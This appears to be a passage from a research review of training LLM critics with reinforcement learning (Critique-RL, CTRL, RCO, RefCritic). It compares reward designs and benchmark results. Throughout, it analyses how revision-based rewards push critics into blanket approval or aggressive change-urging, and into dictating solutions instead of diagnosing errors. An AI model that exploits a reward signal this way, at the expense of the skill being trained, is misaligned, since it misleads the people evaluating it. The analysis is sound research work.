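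The critics became conservative when the reward was the correctness of the revision or the change in correctness. Fewer right answers turned wrong, but repairs increased little because the critics encouraged the reviser to keep its answers. The graded reward, which gives 1.0 for a repair and 0.2 for keeping a right answer, made the critic aggressive. It produced more repairs but did not effectively reduce the number of right answers that turned wrong. Under every reward, the critic got better at judging either right attempts or wrong ones and worse at judging the other kind.

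Xi and colleagues suggest that this happens because all three rewards depend on the reviser's answers and not on the critic's judgement. The proportion of right answers probably determines which bias each reward produces. The solver got about 66% of GSM8K problems right on its own. If a critic couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, and urging a change repaired 40% of the wrong answers and spoiled 30% of the right ones, then urging a change on 100 attempts would repair about 14 answers and spoil about 20.

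| Reward, summed over 100 attempts | Approve every answer | Urge a change every time |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the revision | 66 | 60 |
| Change in correctness | 0 | −6 |
| Graded reward | 13 | 23 |

The first two rewards favour approval by the same margin, which fits the finding that both produced conservative critics. The graded reward favours urging a change, because the penalty for spoiling a right answer is only 0.2. The critic does not have to locate an error in either case.

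The experiments don't show whether an aggressive critic solves every problem again and dictates its own answer or just tells the reviser to reconsider.

### Training the verdict first

Critique-RL addresses this by training the critic in two stages of 500 steps each. In the first, the critic earns a reward only for a correct verdict on the attempt, so the reviser plays no part. In the second, it earns the solver-success reward plus a smaller reward for a correct verdict, and a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic helps preserve what it learned. Xi and colleagues give the weight on the second-stage verdict reward as 0.2 in the main text but 0.9 in an appendix.

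The table compares this with their own run of CTRL's method, which uses the solver-success reward without a reward for verdicts. The figures are percentages. In each row, the critic and the solver come from the same base model.

| Solver and benchmark | Accuracy, no critic | Accuracy, CTRL's method | Accuracy, two stages | Correct verdicts, CTRL's method | Correct verdicts, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
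| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 36.9 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 69.3 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 66.0 | 70.6 | 75.9 | 76.7 | 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 45.7 | 53.9 | 58.4 | 71.4 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 75.7 | 81.4 | 87.7 | 83.4 | 90.4 |

The two-stage critics were better on both measures in every row, and by a wide margin on verdicts. But better verdicts alone helped the reviser little. For the smaller model on MATH, the first stage raised the share of correct verdicts from 66.5% to 78.7%, while the reviser's accuracy rose only from 44.2% to 45.9%. The second stage raised accuracy to 48.6%. When Xi and colleagues removed the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second stage, accuracy reached 47.3% and the share of correct verdicts fell slightly to 77.7%.

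In one of their published examples, the critic noticed after the first stage that an answer was wrong, but its suggestion was poor and the revision failed. After the second stage, it also noticed the error, and its suggestion led to a correct answer. The solver-success reward thus seems to have improved the critic's suggestions, which are also where it could dictate a solution. The verdict reward can't prevent the critic from doing so, because a critic can correctly reject an answer and then dictate the solution.

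Xi and colleagues also paired their critics, based on Qwen2.5-7B, with stronger solvers. On TheoremQA, Qwen2.5-72B answered 21.4% of questions correctly without help. The critic trained with CTRL's method gave correct verdicts 21.1% of the time, so it can't have rejected more than about 27% of the wrong answers. It probably approved nearly everything, since approving every answer would give 21.4% correct verdicts. The reviser's accuracy rose only to 21.5%. With the two-stage critic, 46.6% of verdicts were correct and the reviser's accuracy reached 23.5%.

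A third solver, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons at length before answering, was right 21.6% of the time on its own. The CTRL-style critic's verdicts were right 21.3% of the time, so it also missed most of the wrong answers. Yet accuracy after revision rose to 29.0%. Most of this gain probably came from having a second try, since the critic rarely flagged an error. The two-stage critic's verdicts were right 51.1% of the time, but accuracy with it was only slightly higher, at 30.4%.

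Xi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate 600 critiques that had led to a repaired answer, giving it the correct answers and solutions for reference. GPT-4o found the verdict correct in 96.2% of them and rated 93.3% as high quality. Because the sample contains only successful critiques, it provides little evidence about the critic's usual output. In about 23 of the 600 cases, the reviser repaired its answer even though the critic had given the wrong verdict. The rating also wasn't designed to detect handovers, and a critique that dictated a correct solution could easily count as high quality. Sorting the 600 critiques into diagnoses, dictated fixes, rewrites and answer leaks would have given a direct estimate of how often successful critiques handed over the solution.

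### What human raters preferred

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, asked people why they preferred one critique to another. Their method, RCO, loosens the solver-success reward so that it also works for tasks such as dialogue and summarisation, where no checker can mark an answer right or wrong. The critic writes four critiques of each response, and the reviser writes five revisions for each critique. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, compares every revision with the original response twice, swapping the order the second time. The critique's reward is the share of these ten comparisons that its revisions win, with ties counting as half.

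Yu and colleagues compared RCO with DPCO, in which the same judge model compares the critiques themselves and the critic learns to write the kind the judge prefers. RCO instead rewards a critique for the revision that follows it, so the comparison helps show what a reward based on revisions teaches. With a critic based on LLaMA-3-8B, the accuracy of revised answers on GSM8K was 58.1% before training the critic, 60.8% after DPCO and 71.0% after RCO.

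Three doctoral students then compared critiques of 200 responses, 40 from each of five tasks. They preferred RCO's critique to DPCO's in 38.0% of cases and DPCO's in 29.5%, with ties in the rest. The gap was wider for the revisions that followed, at 47.5% to 27.0%. The students also chose the main reason for each preference from four options: the critique was more accurate, analysed the errors more thoroughly, was clearer, or was more constructive. The last option covered both constructive suggestions and detailed steps for revision.

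According to Yu and colleagues, RCO's critiques stood out as correct and clear, with feasible suggestions or detailed steps that the reviser could easily follow. DPCO's critiques often analysed the response in more depth, but their suggestions tended to be vague, and some misidentified what they were supposed to criticise. Rewarding the revision therefore seems to have shifted the critiques from analysis towards instructions. Some of these instructions may be dictated fixes, but the "constructive" option doesn't distinguish a hint from a complete procedure.

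One of the paper's examples shows how much the instructions can contain. A bag of crisps weighs 300 grams and holds five servings of 250 calories, and someone with 200 calories left for the day wants to know how many grams they can eat. The solver wrote a program that used an invented conversion factor of 4 between grams and calories. RCO's critique correctly identified this assumption, but it also included instructions to multiply the servings by the calories per serving, and then to divide the remaining calories by the calories per gram. The solver only had to work out the calories per gram, 1,250 / 300, and do the final division to get 48 grams. The students preferred this critique mainly for its thoroughness.

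Human preference is unlikely to push a critic away from dictating fixes, because a person who wants a better answer will reasonably find detailed steps more useful than an explanation that leaves the repair to a weak model. The preferences were also fairly noisy. Pairs of students agreed on 58.5% to 63% of comparisons between critiques and 73.5% to 79.5% of comparisons between revisions. A developer who wanted raters to reward diagnosis would have to ask them whether the critique located the error, separately from whether its advice was helpful.

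### Longer outputs and better error location

RefCritic is the main evidence that training on the reviser's success doesn't have to produce critics that hand over solutions. Its critics became much better at locating errors, as the ProcessBench scores showed. During reinforcement learning, the average length of their outputs rose from about 500 tokens to 3,500 for the critic based on Qwen2.5-14B, and from 3,000 to 8,000 for the one based on R1-Qwen-14B. Tang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more detailed critiques, which made it possible to judge individual steps.

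The extra length doesn't necessarily help the reviser. RefCritic outputs long reasoning, a verdict, and suggestions for improvement, and the reviser receives only the suggestions. Most of the growth was probably in the reasoning, where the critic can check the attempt line by line, or solve the problem again and see where the attempt departs from its own solution. A critic that re-solves the problem would get better at both locating errors and supplying solutions, so it could score high on error location and still hand over solutions in its suggestions.

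Results from earlier stages of training make diagnosis more plausible. After supervised training, the Qwen critic's verdicts on problems from the 2025 AIME were right 80.6% of the time, up from 51.8%. But the reviser's accuracy was 15.0% after the trained critic's critiques, compared with 14.5% after the untrained model's. Tang and colleagues found that the critiques typically located the error but gave vague suggestions or restated the problem, and that critics often reached the right verdict through flawed reasoning.

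Reinforcement learning then raised the reviser's accuracy to 21.2%. More than half of this rise came while the reward depended only on verdicts, when accuracy reached 18.5%. A critic earns no reward for supplying a fix at this stage, so that improvement probably came from better reasoning about the attempt. The solver-success reward added only the last 1.6 points.

The critics had trained only on mathematics, but they also helped a little with programming. On LiveCodeBench, R1-Qwen-14B's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 54.1% with its trained critic, compared with 52.4% when the untrained model criticised its own programs. This suggests that some of what the critic learned was general, since it couldn't have applied memorised mathematical solutions to code. However, its base model could already program, so the critic may have supplied better solutions there too.

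RefCritic's training also had safeguards that CTRL's lacked, including a screen for leaks in the supervised examples and a reward for correct verdicts in every reinforcement learning run. The results therefore show that a critic can learn to locate errors when solver success is part of its reward, but they don't show what it learns when solver success is the whole reward. Running CTRL's critic on ProcessBench before and after reinforcement learning would test the second case directly, at least for mathematics.
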